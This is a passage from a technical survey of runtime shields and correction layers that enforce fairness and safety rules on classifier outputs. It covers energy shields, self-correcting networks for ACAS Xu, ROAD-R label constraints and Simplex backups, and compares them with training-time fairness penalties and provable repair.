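Dynamic also reduced accuracy the least. For demographic parity with a threshold of 0.1, it lowered accuracy by 0.5 to 2.1 percentage points, depending on the data. Static-Fair lowered it by 2.0 to 8.5 points and Static-BW by 6.0 to 11.9. Dynamic's accuracy losses shrank in later periods. This makes sense because one unbalanced period hardly changes the overall rates when the record is long.

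Dynamic requires a new computation at every review, but an employer can easily wait the second or so it takes. Cano and colleagues recommend the static shields for fast decisions, such as placing online advertisements, and Dynamic for uses such as banking, where there is time to compute.

### Intervening when the odds get too low

All these shields are designed to rule out an unfair result completely when their conditions hold. *Algorithmic Fairness* proposes a less demanding rule for a single review after T decisions. Cano and colleagues describe it for a simplified setting with one stream of decisions, where the share of acceptances must end up inside a target range. After each recommendation, the shield uses the classifier's known acceptance rate to calculate the chance that the share would end up in the range if the shield confirmed this decision and never intervened again. It confirms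 the recommendation if that chance is at least 1 − δ, say 95%, and reverses it otherwise.

Suppose a classifier accepts each applicant with probability 0.5, a company must accept between 40 and 60 of 100 applicants, and the shield requires 95% confidence that the company will meet this target. After 89 decisions the company has accepted 37 people, and the classifier recommends rejecting the 90th. If the shield confirms the rejection, the company must accept at least three of the last ten applicants. The probability of this is 1 − 56/1024, or about 94.5%, so the shield accepts the 90th applicant instead. The company then needs only two more acceptances, and the probability rises to 98.9%. If the required confidence were 90%, the shield would have confirmed the rejection.

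The paper's theorem guarantees a fair result with probability at least 1 − δ, but if the classifier starts above that level, the shield makes every run end fair. Suppose the level is 95%. Before each decision, the chance of a fair ending is a weighted average of the chance after an acceptance and the chance after a rejection. If the average is at least 95%, at least one of the two must be as well, so the shield can always choose a decision that keeps the chance at 95% or more. After the last decision the chance can only be 0 or 1, so it must be 1. The confidence level determines how early the shield steps in.

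The rule as printed can fail when a classifier starts below the required level. Suppose the classifier accepts half of all applicants and the target is 70% to 80%. The rule would reverse nearly every recommendation, including acceptances, so the acceptance rate would stay near half. The rule needs an additional check that a reversal improves the odds of meeting the target. This matters because strongly biased classifiers need a shield most.

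The rule also doesn't account for the cost of each reversal. A version that minimized expected cost for a given confidence level would be better, but Cano and colleagues say that the obvious way to extend the fixed-horizon recursion to it takes time that grows exponentially with the number of decisions. They leave the problem open.

### Energy shields

Even when periodic shields work, they only keep the gap below the threshold, so a record can stay just inside the limit for ten years. The same three researchers addressed this in *Energy Shields for Fairness*, presented at a conference in Montreal in June 2026. An energy shield aims to keep the record within a wide range from early on and have it eventually settle into a narrower one.

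The main version again tracks only the share of acceptances so far in a single stream of decisions. This fits the paper's example of an advertising platform that shows each visitor an advertisement from one of two companies. Choosing one company means rejecting the other, so if both bid the same amount, each should get half the space.

The shield acts at random, with a probability given by an energy function ζ. For each possible share m between 0 and 1, ζ(m) is a number between 0 and 1. The function is shaped like a bowl: it is zero and flat at one point, called the pivot, never decreases as m moves away from the pivot, and is positive at both 0 and 1. The shield then applies this rule:

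- If the share is at or below the pivot, it confirms every acceptance and reverses a rejection with probability ζ(m).
- If the share is above the pivot, it confirms every rejection and reverses an acceptance with probability ζ(m).

The shield intervenes more often the further the record has moved from the pivot. Unlike the fixed-horizon shield, it doesn't use the classifier's confidence, so it is as likely to reverse a clear decision as a borderline one.

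### Where the record settles

Suppose a classifier accepts 65% of cases and the long-run target is 50%. The shield's pivot then has to be below the target, for example at 0.4. The shield never intervenes when the share of accepted cases is at the pivot, so with a pivot of 0.5 the classifier would keep pushing the share above 50%. The share settles between the pivot and the classifier's own rate, at the point where the shield's overrides offset the classifier's upward push.

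The force needed at the target follows from a short calculation. If the shield reverses a fraction ζ of the classifier's acceptances, the final acceptance rate is 0.65 × (1 − ζ). For this to equal 0.5, ζ must be 0.15 ÷ 0.65, or about 0.23. One suitable function from the paper's exponential family is

ζ(m) = 1 − exp(−26.2 × (m − 0.4)²)

| Share accepted so far | Chance of reversing an acceptance | Resulting chance of accepting the next case |
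|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0 | 0.65 |
| 0.45 | 0.06 | 0.61 |
| 0.50 | 0.23 | 0.50 |
| 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.23 |

If the share is 0.6, the probability that the next decision is an acceptance is 0.23, so the share tends to fall. If it is 0.45, that probability is 0.61, so the share tends to rise. At 0.5 it tends neither to rise nor to fall. A simpler rule that reversed 23% of acceptances regardless of past decisions would also give an average share of 50% in the long run, but it would not correct the share when it drifted from 50% by chance.

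*Energy Shields for Fairness* proves that this works in general. If the classifier accepts with a fixed probability p that the shield knows, the share converges to a target m* with probability 1 exactly when

ζ(m*) = (p − m*) ÷ p if p is above or equal to the target, and
ζ(m*) = (m* − p) ÷ (1 − p) if p is below it,

with the pivot on the far side of the target from p. The proof starts from how an average changes. If z is the latest decision, 1 for accept and 0 for reject, then after t decisions

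new share = old share + (z − old share) ÷ t

Each decision moves the share less than the last, so random fluctuations fade while the steady pull toward the target adds up. The distance from the target shrinks at nearly the rate 1/√t, about as fast as an ordinary average approaches its expected value.

In the long run, the shield changes a fraction |p − m*| of all decisions, which is 15% here. This is the minimum, because moving the acceptance rate by 15 percentage points requires changing at least 15% of the decisions. The shape of the bowl away from the target doesn't affect this fraction, but it does affect how close the record stays to the target along the way.

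Convergence with probability 1 means that every run, except in cases of probability zero, eventually enters the narrow target range and stays there. But no fixed number of decisions is enough for all runs. A regulator who checks after two years needs a guarantee that holds at that time, which convergence doesn't provide.

### How soon the guarantee takes effect

For this purpose the paper gives a bound on the chance that the share is outside a tolerated range from L to U after t decisions:

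P(outside) ≤ exp(−t(m* − L)² ÷ 32) + exp(−t(U − m*)² ÷ 32)

The bound applies after a short initial period, or burn-in, because a few early decisions can move the share a long way. After four decisions, for instance, the share can only be 0, 1/4, 1/2, 3/4 or 1, so no shield could keep it between 0.6 and 0.7.

Suppose the target is 0.5 and the range is 0.4 to 0.6, so the margin is 0.1 on both sides. For 95% confidence, 2 × exp(−0.01t ÷ 32) must be at most 0.05, which gives

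t ≥ 3,200 × ln 40 ≈ 11,800

An employer that makes 500 decisions a year would wait more than 23 years for this assurance, which covers only one given moment. To be 95% sure that the share never leaves the range again, we have to add up the bound for all later moments, and the wait grows to about 37,600 decisions.

The shield does much better than this. Even without a shield, a classifier that accepts exactly half of all cases has a 96.5% probability of being inside the range after 100 decisions. The constant of 32 comes from a series of cautious estimates in the proof.

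The theorem also assumes that both the pivot and the classifier's own rate lie inside the tolerated range. An acceptance rate of 65% is outside 0.4 to 0.6, so the theorem as stated doesn't cover the case worked out above for that range. It does apply with a range of 0.35 to 0.65, where it guarantees 95% after about 5,250 decisions.

Because the bound is so loose, the paper uses it only for the distant future. For the first several thousand decisions, a program calculates the exact chance of a violation by working through every possible count of acceptances. It then searches for the gentlest shield that meets the target. Another theorem in the paper shows that, after the burn-in, a steeper energy function with the same pivot never leads to more violations. The program can therefore order a family of functions by steepness and repeatedly halve the search interval to find the least steep one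 that meets the target. In the paper's tests, the exact calculation covered up to 15,000 decisions, and its running time grew with the square of the number of decisions.

In a simulation in the paper, the classifier accepted 30% of cases, the tolerated range for the share accepted was 0.4 to 0.6, and the long-run target was 0.49 to 0.51. When set to the wide range, the naive and periodic shields kept the share inside it but close to the edge. When set to the narrow range, they intervened much more often. The energy shield stayed within the wide range while moving gradually toward the narrow one, and it intervened more often than the other shields did with the wide range but less often than they did with the narrow one. Holding the share at 0.4 requires changing at least 10% of decisions in the long run, and moving it to 0.5 requires changing 20%, so some of the extra interventions are needed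 to meet the stricter target.

### Two groups with different acceptance rates

For demographic parity, the paper extends the energy function to differences between two acceptance rates, which range from −1 to 1. If group A's rate is too far above group B's, the shield keeps rejections of A and acceptances of B, and it reverses acceptances of A and rejections of B with probability ζ. A similar convergence theorem holds.

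However, the shield no longer makes the fewest possible changes. In one of the paper's simulations, the classifier accepts 70% of group A and 40% of group B, and A makes up 80% of the applicants. To close the gap completely, the chance of reversal must settle at 0.3 ÷ 1.3, again about 0.23. Both groups then have an acceptance rate of about 54%. This changes 15.7% of all decisions. Members of A who lose an acceptance make up 12.9% of applicants, and members of B who gain one make up 2.8%. Raising B's rate to 70% and leaving A alone would close the same gap by changing only 6% of decisions. The energy shield does not do this because it uses the same reversal probability for both groups, so most of its reversals fall on the larger one.

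The bound is also weaker for two groups, because the smaller group's rate takes longer to settle. With a margin of 0.1 on both sides, the 95% guarantee requires about 23,600 decisions if the groups are equally large, and about 118,000 if one group makes up 10% of applicants.

The paper compares the two-group version with Static-Fair and Dynamic over 500 people, in 18 combinations of dataset, protected attribute and training method. The datasets are the census, COMPAS and German loan data. All three shields allowed a gap of up to 0.15, and the energy shield also had a long-run target of 0.075.

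| Average over 18 classifiers | Energy | Static-Fair | Dynamic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap after a third of the run | 0.043 | 0.045 | 0.072 |
| Gap at the end | 0.026 | 0.036 | 0.072 |
| Interventions | 24.7 | 23.5 | 5.9 |

The energy shield had the smallest final gap, 0.026, and intervened about as often as Static-Fair. Dynamic intervened a quarter as often and ended with a gap of 0.072, well within its only target of 0.15. Whether the energy shield is better therefore depends on how much a company values the smaller gap. A Dynamic shield with a threshold of 0.075 would have been a closer comparison, but the two-group experiment didn't include one.

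The averages also hide an exception in the German loan data. When gender was the protected attribute, the energy shield ended with the largest gap of the three shields for every training method. With the ordinary classifier, its final gap was 0.095, above its own long-run target, after an average of only 0.6 interventions per run. These classifiers were probably close to fair already, so the search produced a shield that intervened very little, and the final gap depended largely on chance. All the intervention counts are multiples of 0.2, which suggests that each is an average of only five runs.

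## Shields that enforce safety rules on a classifier's outputs

A fairness shield has to evaluate a whole record of decisions, but violations of many safety rules can be detected from a single case. Suppose a lender forbids any loan whose monthly repayment exceeds the applicant's monthly income. A shield can enforce this rule without storing information about earlier applicants, but it has to read the application's repayment and income figures, which a fairness shield never receives. It rejects the loan if the repayment is too high and otherwise confirms the classifier's recommendation, without planning over a horizon or comparing costs.

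Such a shield needs only the parts of the input that the rule mentions. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly builds each shield for a learning agent from a simplified model that keeps only the features relevant to the safety rule. Some rules don't mention the input at all. For example, if a model labels a traffic light both red and green, the shield can detect the mistake from the output alone.

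Fairness and safety shields also affect accuracy differently. A fairness shield may have to reverse a correct recommendation to keep the gap small. If a safety rule holds for every correct answer, any output that breaks it is wrong, so correcting that output can't reverse a correct answer. The traffic light rule meets this condition. The lender's rule may not, because a few rejected applicants might have repaid from savings.

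Cano Córdoba covers both goals in one formal framework and also tests safety shields that keep simulated cars from hitting other road users. Those shields have to plan ahead, whereas the rules below apply to one output at a time.

### Reordering the scores

When a classifier has more than two possible answers, a rule can forbid one without determining which of the others to give. ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, is an example. Its original version is a 2 GB table, too large for many aircraft computers, so engineers trained 45 small neural networks to approximate it. Each network takes the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds, and scores five pieces of advice: "clear of conflict", which means no change of course, and a weak or strong turn to either side.

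Under one of the ten safety rules for these networks, "clear of conflict" must not have the highest score when another aircraft is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, almost straight ahead and approaching at high speed. The rule allows the network to give any of the four turns the highest score.

Leino, Fromherz and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Correcting Neural Networks For Safe Classification*, attached a self-correcting layer to the end of such a network. The layer reads the network's input and its scores but leaves its weights alone. It enforces rules of the form "if the input lies in this region, the scores must satisfy these comparisons", and it works as follows:

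1. The layer checks the scores against every rule that applies to the input. If they comply, it releases them unchanged.
2. Otherwise, it lists the sets of comparisons that would satisfy all those rules. The rule above gives four sets, one for each turn that could rank above "clear of conflict".
3. It moves the sets that allow the network's top class to stay on top to the front of the list.
4. It takes the first set that contains no contradiction. To test for one, it draws an arrow from each class that must rank higher to the class that must rank lower. The set is contradictory exactly when the arrows form a loop.
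5. It ranks the classes in an order that fits the arrows, with the network's top class first if no arrow points to it.
6. It sorts the original scores from highest to lowest and assigns them to the classes in their new order.

If every set contains a contradiction, the layer gives no answer.

Leino and colleagues illustrate this with another rule, under which "clear of conflict" must not have the lowest score when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. In their example, the layer satisfies the rule by ranking "clear of conflict" above turn 2:

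| Advice | Original score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|
| Clear of conflict | 100 | 300 |
| Turn 1 | 900 | 900 |
| Turn 2 | 300 | 140 |
| Turn 3 | 140 | 100 |
| Turn 4 | 500 | 500 |

Turn 1 still ranks first, so the advice doesn't change. Swapping the scores of "clear of conflict" and turn 3 would have satisfied the rule with a smaller change, but the layer accepts the first workable set of comparisons without searching for the smallest change.

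Leino and colleagues prove that the layer keeps the network's top class whenever the rules allow at least one ranking with that class on top. So if the rules always permit the correct answer, the layer never turns a correct answer into a wrong one. When the rules forbid the top class, the layer is designed to preserve the rest of the order, but no theorem guarantees a good replacement.

### What the aircraft tests measured

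Nine of the ten ACAS Xu rules fit this format. The tenth limits the size of a score instead of its rank. Earlier verification work had found violations in 36 of the 45 networks, and the layer guarantees that all 45 comply. Leino and colleagues compared the layer with ART, a training method that penalises rule violations. ART also produced 45 safe networks, but their average accuracy was about 94%, compared with 100% for the networks with the layer.

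The perfect score is largely due to the test's design. The original training data were not public, so the test used 5,000 random inputs per network, with the original network's answers as the correct labels. Accuracy therefore meant agreement with the original network, which scored 100% by definition. None of the test inputs required a change to the top class, so the experiment confirms that the layer leaves permitted advice alone but provides no evidence about the quality of the turns it would choose to replace forbidden advice.

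A further problem is that ACAS Xu's final advice can break a rule that the network's scores satisfy. Because the sensors are imprecise, the system considers several possible positions, averages the network's scores weighted by the probability of each position, and chooses the advice with the highest average. Suppose two positions are equally likely. In the first, "clear of conflict" scores 5, a left turn 6 and everything else 0. In the second, "clear of conflict" scores 5, a right turn 6 and everything else 0. The head-on rule holds in both cases, so the layer changes nothing. But the average is 5 for "clear of conflict" and 3 for each turn, so the system advises no change of course. A shield would have to act after the averaging to guarantee that the final advice follows the rule.

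Leino and colleagues also tested a binary classifier that predicts whether two vehicles will collide. Each of its 500 rules requires the network to give the same answer throughout a small region around one input. The original network provably met 328 of the rules, ART met 481 and the self-correcting network met all 500. Accuracy was 99.9% with the layer and 96.8% with ART. However, each rule treats the network's own answer at the center of the region as correct, so the layer enforces that answer throughout the region even if it is wrong.

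The layer added little delay: 0.26 milliseconds per decision for the aircraft networks and 0.82 milliseconds for an image classifier with 100 classes and about 24 million parameters. The delay depends mainly on the number of classes, because the layer does not use the network's internal computations.

### Rules about combinations of labels

Many classifiers assign several labels at once, and a safety rule may forbid certain combinations. *ROAD-R* (Giunchiglia, Stoian and colleagues, 2022) gives 243 such rules for street videos filmed from a self-driving car. For each object, a model decides which of 41 labels apply, such as "pedestrian", "moving away" and "left pavement". The rules reduce the number of possible combinations from 2⁴¹, or about 2.2 trillion, to 4,985,868.

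Six models that were among the best at the time broke at least one rule in more than 90% of their predictions. All six sometimes reported a light that was both red and green. But the 90% figure also includes predictions with missing labels, because one rule requires every object to have a type and another requires every object except a traffic light to have a location. A prediction with no labels breaks exactly these two rules. The typical prediction broke about two rules, so many of the violations may have been missing labels rather than contradictions.

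Giunchiglia and colleagues tried penalising violations during training, correcting the outputs at run time, and both. The run-time corrector is a solver outside the model that searches for the permitted combination of labels with the lowest total weight of changes, which took about a millisecond at most. One version weights every change equally, while the other gives more weight to changing a label if the model is usually accurate on that label and confident in this case.

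The second version resembles the fairness shield's intervention cost. Suppose a model predicts a red light with confidence 0.9 and a green light with confidence 0.55, and is generally equally accurate on both labels. Removing either label repairs the prediction with one change, so with equal costs the solver could remove either. With weighted costs, it removes the green light.

The table gives the average detection score of the six models, on a scale from 0 to 100. The training rows use the penalty that ranked best on this measure.

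| Method | Average score | Predictions that break a rule |
|---|---|---|
| No use of the rules | 29.57 | Over 90% |
| Run-time correction, equal costs | 29.30 | None |
| Run-time correction, weighted costs | 29.64 | None |
| Training penalty | 30.25 | No significant reduction |
| Training penalty and weighted correction | 30.35 | None |

The penalty improved the models' detection but hardly affected how often their outputs broke the rules. Only run-time correction stopped the violations, and it almost never changed the score by much. Giunchiglia and colleagues report each method at its best setting, so differences of a tenth of a point mean little.

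Correction with equal costs lowered the score for all six models, even though it only changed predictions that were already wrong. This can happen because the score is calculated label by label, so a prediction with one wrong label still gets credit for the others. The solver may remove one of those correct labels to satisfy the rule.

*PiShield* (Stoian, Tatomir and colleagues, 2024) is a software package that provides this kind of correction as a layer. A company that can't modify its model can place the layer outside it and correct the outputs at run time. A developer with full access can attach the layer to the network and train the two together. In either case, the layer receives only the network's outputs and a file of rules about them, so unlike the self-correcting layer, it can't check whether the input lies in a dangerous region. *DisjunctiveNet* (2026) identifies the same limitation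 in MultiplexNet, a constraint layer from 2022.

When networks were trained with the PiShield layer, scores rose from 0.225 to 0.241 for predicting gene functions and from 0.288 to 0.303 for labelling road events. Stoian and colleagues compared these networks only with networks that had no PiShield layer, so the figures don't separate the benefit of training with the layer from the benefit of using it to correct the final outputs.

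### Whether training with the layer helps

Zhao, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue in *CAffNet* that correcting a network only after training may give worse results than training the network and the corrector together. Their work covers numerical limits on outputs in general, not classifiers specifically. *CASPER* (Konathala, Andolfi and Giunchiglia, 2026) offers a more direct test for classification, using a layer that can work as a separate step after an existing model or as part of the network during training.

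In one experiment, a network had to find the lowest-weight path across a map from the computer game Warcraft II. A path was valid if it was connected, stayed on the map and reached the goal. The table shows the percentage of maps on which the network produced a valid path and the percentage on which it found the lowest-weight one.

| Use of the layer | Valid, 12×12 map | Cheapest, 12×12 map | Valid, 30×30 map | Cheapest, 30×30 map |
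|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.5 | 59.7 | 6.4 | 5.1 |
| Training only | 60.5 | 57.8 | 9.4 | 5.7 |
| Run time only | 100 | 78.3 | 100 | 11.5 |
| Both | 100 | 78.7 | 100 | 12.1 |

Nearly all the improvement came from using the layer at run time. Training with it and then removing it left the network about as unreliable as before.

The way the layer adjusts scores helps explain why training with it adds so little. For a single choice, CASPER selects the allowed option with the highest score and raises it just above the forbidden ones. Suppose three options score 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, and only the first is allowed. With a margin of 0.01, the layer changes the scores to 0.405, 0.395 and 0.2. Because the layer fixes the difference between the first two scores, the network can no longer learn from training how to change one relative to the other. Konathala and colleagues add a term to the training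 objective that restores some of this information. Without that term, the network found slightly fewer lowest-weight paths when the layer was used during both training and run time than when it was used only at run time.

When there are several choices, CASPER makes them in the order the designer sets. It prepares the rules in advance so that no early choice can make a later one impossible. This guarantees a valid result but not the best one. In the traffic light example, if the designer puts green before red, CASPER keeps the green light at 0.55 and then has to remove the red light at 0.9.

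*Synthetic Neurosymbolic Task Generation with Controlled Constraint Complexity* (Buleshnyi, Zombori and Benedikt, November 2026) also supports correction at run time. The study generated artificial tasks with yes-or-no outputs and varied the number of rules. With two rules per output, an ordinary network broke a rule in 10.5% of its predictions. A solver that changed as few outputs as possible at run time removed these violations and raised accuracy by 3.9 percentage points. A correction layer built into training raised accuracy by only 1.0 point with two rules per output and lowered it by 1.6 points with four.

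Here a prediction counts as accurate only if every output is right, so one that breaks a rule is already wrong. The solver could therefore only raise accuracy or leave it unchanged, unlike the correction in ROAD-R that weights all label changes equally. This suggests that the built-in layer reduced accuracy through its effect on training.

The most accurate model in this comparison had no access to the rules. It predicted the outputs one at a time, each based on the earlier ones, and learned most of the rules from the data. With two rules per output, it was 7.5 points more accurate than the ordinary network and broke a rule in only 1.1% of cases. A better model can thus leave a shield very little to correct, but it doesn't guarantee that every rule will be followed. Buleshnyi and colleagues suggest adding the solver to this model but didn't test the combination. Their rules apply to one case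 at a time, and they say fairness would need rules that cover several cases.

### Handing over to a verified backup

Correction layers use the classifier's own scores to choose a replacement, whereas in runtime assurance engineers prepare the replacement in advance. Lui Sha described a well-known design, the Simplex architecture, in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). A complex controller runs the machine as long as a simpler, verified controller could still take over and keep it safe. A monitor checks this condition and hands control to the simpler controller before the condition fails. The monitor and the simpler controller are both outside the complex controller.

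For example, suppose a car is approaching a stationary obstacle at 20 meters per second, and the backup controller brakes at 5 meters per second squared. The car needs 20² ÷ (2 × 5) = 40 meters to stop. If the monitor checks every half second and the complex controller might accelerate at 2 meters per second squared between checks, the car could travel 10.25 meters and reach 21 meters per second before the next check. It would then need another 44.1 meters to stop. The backup must therefore take over if the obstacle is less than 54.35 meters away, even if the complex controller is behaving well at that moment.

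The self-correcting layer would intervene only if the current scores broke a rule. It needs no model of how the car moves, whereas the Simplex monitor must determine what the backup can still achieve. However, Simplex doesn't depend on the complex controller for a good second choice. A backup could also take over when contradictory rules leave a self-correcting layer without an answer.

A backup that can do the whole job is hard to find. For ACAS Xu, the obvious candidate is the original table, but engineers built the networks because the table was too large for many aircraft. For conversation, there may be no verified controller. In *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains*, Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati (2026) placed a second model outside a conversational system to check its proposed replies against written rules. The second model can block a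 reply, request a new one or redirect the conversation. They used this setup in home autism therapy and in schools, but they don't claim a formal guarantee, because the checking model may misjudge the situation and social norms are hard to turn into exact rules.

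## The case for changing the model or its thresholds before deployment

Shields, correction layers and backup controllers all leave a flawed model in place and deal with its mistakes as they occur. A company can instead remove the flaw before deployment. It then has one decision rule, which it can test and publish, and two people with the same application get the same answer regardless of who applied before them, which a fairness shield can't guarantee. In the two-applicant example, the optimal shield rejected a speaker of A whom the classifier had recommended, because a speaker of B might come next.

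A developer who changes the model can also use everything in the application. If a hiring model gives too much weight to an unbroken employment history, retraining can reduce that weight, whereas a fairness shield never sees the employment history. A fixed rule also needs no record of past decisions or extra program that might fail. Han, Chi and colleagues (2023) note in *FFB*, their benchmark of training-time methods, that a model changed by these methods doesn't need to know an applicant's group to make a decision.

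A theorem in *Fairness vs Performance* (Wilms and Heitz, 2026) supports this position. It covers every possible rule that bases a decision on an applicant's features, including their group. For a wide range of fairness measures, the rules that best trade off the decision-maker's goals against fairness all apply a separate cut-off for each group to the applicant's true probability of success.

The theorem also limits what a shield can achieve on average. Suppose applicants arrive independently of one another. Averaging a shield's decisions over all the records it might have at a given point produces an acceptance probability that depends only on the applicant's features, which is a fixed but randomised rule. By the theorem, some pair of group cut-offs is at least as accurate as that rule and has no larger gap in acceptance probabilities. A shield's advantage must therefore come from correcting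 for chance variation in individual runs, which matters little for a bank that makes many thousands of decisions a year.

### Adding fairness to the training objective

Training adjusts a model's weights in small steps to reduce a number called the loss, which measures how far the model's scores are from the correct answers. The simplest way to make the model fairer is to add a penalty:

total loss = prediction error + λ × unfairness

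The developer chooses λ. At zero, training ignores fairness, and larger values make it give up more accuracy for a smaller gap.

The gap in acceptance rates can't serve directly as the penalty. A tiny change in the weights usually moves nobody across the cut-off, so the gap stays the same and gives training no direction to follow. DiffDP, a method for demographic parity, uses the scores instead:

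unfairness = |average score in group A − average score in group B|

This substitute can miss a gap in acceptance rates. Suppose the cut-off is 0.5, three speakers of A score 0.6, 0.6 and 0.3, and three speakers of B score 0.9, 0.3 and 0.3. Both groups average 0.5, so the penalty is zero, but the model accepts two speakers of A and only one of B.

A second method penalises any statistical dependence between score and group, measured by the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC). If two people from the same group tend to have more similar scores than two people from different groups, the score carries information about the group. In the simplest version, similarity is 1 for identical scores and 0 otherwise. If pairs are drawn at random from the six applicants, allowing the same person twice, two draws from the same group match with probability 5/9, and two from different groups match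 with probability 2/9. The penalty is proportional to 5/9 + 5/9 − 2 × 2/9 = 2/3, so HSIC detects the difference that DiffDP missed. In practice, the method uses a smoother measure of similarity.

LAFTR ("learning adversarially fair and transferable representations") trains a second model as an opponent to the main network. The main network condenses each application into a list of numbers and makes its prediction from that list, while the opponent learns to guess the applicant's group from the same list. The loss combines the prediction error, the error in reconstructing the application from the list, and a penalty that grows as the opponent guesses more accurately. If training works, the list keeps the information needed for the decision but little about the group.

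### What the penalties did to real models

Cano and colleagues trained classifiers with these methods before attaching shields to them. They also used Prejudice Remover, which penalises how much the prediction reveals about a person's group. On the Adult census data, the model predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, and a positive prediction counts as an acceptance. The results below use gender as the protected attribute and give gaps in percentage points.

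| Training method | Accuracy | Demographic parity gap | Equal opportunity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 85.2% | 16.5 | 9.6 |
| DiffDP | 82.5% | 0.2 | 32.8 |
| HSIC | 83.2% | 1.8 | 28.0 |
| Prejudice Remover | 82.5% | 0.1 | 33.1 |
| LAFTR | 85.1% | 14.3 | 1.5 |

DiffDP almost eliminated the gap in acceptance rates but lowered accuracy by 2.7 points. That loss is larger than it sounds, because a model that predicted a low income for everyone would be right 75.2% of the time. Ordinary training improves on this by 10 points and DiffDP by 7.3.

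The equal opportunity gap more than tripled, from 9.6 to 32.8 points. The published accuracy, F1 scores and group sizes allow a rough reconstruction of what happened:

| Share with a positive prediction | Ordinary training | DiffDP |
|---|---|---|
| All men | 24% | 13% |
| All women | 7% | 13% |
| High-earning men | 59% | 36% |
| High-earning women | 49% | 69% |

The gap among high earners grew and changed direction. In these data, about 31% of men and 11% of women earn more than $50,000, so accepting both groups at the same rate can create a gap among high earners even with a perfect model. If that model accepted 20% of each group, it could include every high-earning woman but only 20 of every 31 high-earning men.

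Men's acceptance rate also fell by more than women's rose. *Software Fairness Dilemma* (2025) tested eight methods for reducing bias on tabular data and found a similar pattern, in which gains for one group came with losses for another.

The two measures conflict less when the groups are more alike. In the German loan data, about 73% of one age group and 58% of the other are good credit risks. On this data, DiffDP cut the demographic parity gap from 13.8 to 0.5 points and the equal opportunity gap from 14.7 to 1.8, while accuracy fell from 74.7% to 71.7%.

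However, a penalty doesn't guarantee that the gap will be any particular size. With gender as the protected attribute in the COMPAS data on reoffending, DiffDP reduced the demographic parity gap only from 16.5 to 12.1 points, and LAFTR raised it slightly, to 17.2. Cano and colleagues set the penalty weights by hand and kept them the same for every dataset, so tuning them for each dataset might have given better results.

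Han and colleagues tested training-time methods more thoroughly, in 45,079 experiments on 14 datasets. HSIC had the best overall trade-off between fairness and accuracy, although it did less well on images. For most methods, a larger penalty reliably produced a smaller gap. The exception was adversarial debiasing, a relative of LAFTR in which the opponent predicts the group from the classifier's output. Its results showed no clear pattern.

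Their benchmark also shows how noisy some standard tests are. Over ten random splits of the German data, the ordinary classifier's demographic parity gap between men and women averaged 7.4 points, with a standard deviation of 4.4. In the tests by Cano and colleagues, LAFTR raised that gap from 5.3 to 8.2 points, an increase that could easily be due to chance.

### Training under an explicit limit

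A developer can set the largest acceptable gap and minimise error within it, instead of choosing a penalty and seeing what gap results. Agarwal and colleagues introduced a widely used way to do this in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (2018). The method reduces the constrained problem to a series of problems that differ from ordinary classification only in weighting some mistakes more heavily than others. *A Generalised Exponentiated Gradient Approach to Enhance Fairness* (2026) describes it as an exchange between a learner and an auditor. The learner trains a classifier, the auditor increases the weight on the constraint the classifier violates most, and the learner trains again.

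Suppose the classifier accepts too many speakers of A, and every wrong decision has a loss of 1. The auditor adds 0.1 to the loss for accepting a speaker of A and subtracts 0.1 from the loss for accepting a speaker of B. If an applicant is qualified with probability p, rejecting them has an expected loss of p. Accepting them has an expected loss of 1 − p + 0.1 for A and 1 − p − 0.1 for B. The learner should therefore accept speakers of A when p is above 0.55 and speakers of B when p is above 0.45. So a method that works entirely through training produces a different cut-off for each group, as we would expect from the theorem. If the learner doesn't have the group as an input, it has to approximate these cut-offs using features correlated with group membership.

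The final result is usually a mixture of several classifiers. Suppose one classifier's acceptance rate is 4 percentage points higher for group A than for group B, and another's is 2 points higher for B than for A. Using the first for a random third of applicants and the second for the rest brings the expected gap to zero. But identical applications can then get different decisions depending on the random draw, which weakens the argument that a fixed rule treats them alike.

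A variant called grid search tries many combinations of penalties and keeps a single classifier, which avoids choosing among classifiers at random. *BiMi Sheets* (2025), a set of data sheets on fairness methods, warns that under grid search the gap between two groups' acceptance rates can be twice the limit the developer enters, because the limit applies to each group's distance from the overall rate. With a limit of 0.05 and an overall acceptance rate of 0.50, one group's rate can be 0.45 and the other's 0.55.

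### Retraining and repair for safety rules

To make a model follow safety rules, a developer can penalize violations during training, as the ART method does for the aircraft networks, or search for violations and train the model to correct them. The search uses a verifier, a program that either proves mathematically that the model obeys a rule for every input in a region or finds a counterexample.

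The lender's rule forbids loans whose repayments are larger than the applicant's income. If the verifier finds a forbidden loan that the model would approve, the developer labels the case "reject", adds it to the training data along with similar cases, retrains the model and runs the verifier again. Once the verifier finds no more violations, the developer has a proof that the model follows the rule and needs no shield for it. But this may never happen, because retraining that fixes one violation can create another.

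Provable repair calculates the change to the weights instead. Suppose a network's last layer combines two internal features, h₁ and h₂, into the score 2h₁ + h₂ − 2, and the lender approves loans with scores above zero. A forbidden loan has h₁ = h₂ = 1 and a score of 1. For this loan, the condition "score at most 0" is a linear inequality in the two weights and the constant, so standard optimisation software can find the smallest change that satisfies it. The smallest change, measured by the sum of squared changes, lowers all three numbers by 1/3 and brings the score to 0.

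The repair also affects other people. It lowers the score of an acceptable loan with h₁ = 1.2 and h₂ = 0 from 0.4 to −0.33, so the lender would now reject it. The developer can add a second condition that keeps this score at 0.1 or higher. The smallest change that meets both conditions gives weights of about 1.91 and 0.28 and a constant of −2.19. But every protected case adds a condition, and with enough conditions there may be no solution.

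The same calculation can cover a whole region of inputs if the network is piecewise linear, as many are. Such a network divides the region into pieces on which the score is a linear function of the input. The score on each piece is highest at a corner, so the condition only has to be imposed at the corners. Changing only the last layer does not move the pieces. The method is difficult to apply to a network with many inputs because the number of pieces can be enormous.

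A repaired network needs no monitor for the rules and regions that the proof covers, but the proof applies only to those exact weights. If the vendor retrains the model, the developer has to start again, whereas a shield that enforces the loan rule from outside would still work.

### Adjusting the cut-offs of a finished model

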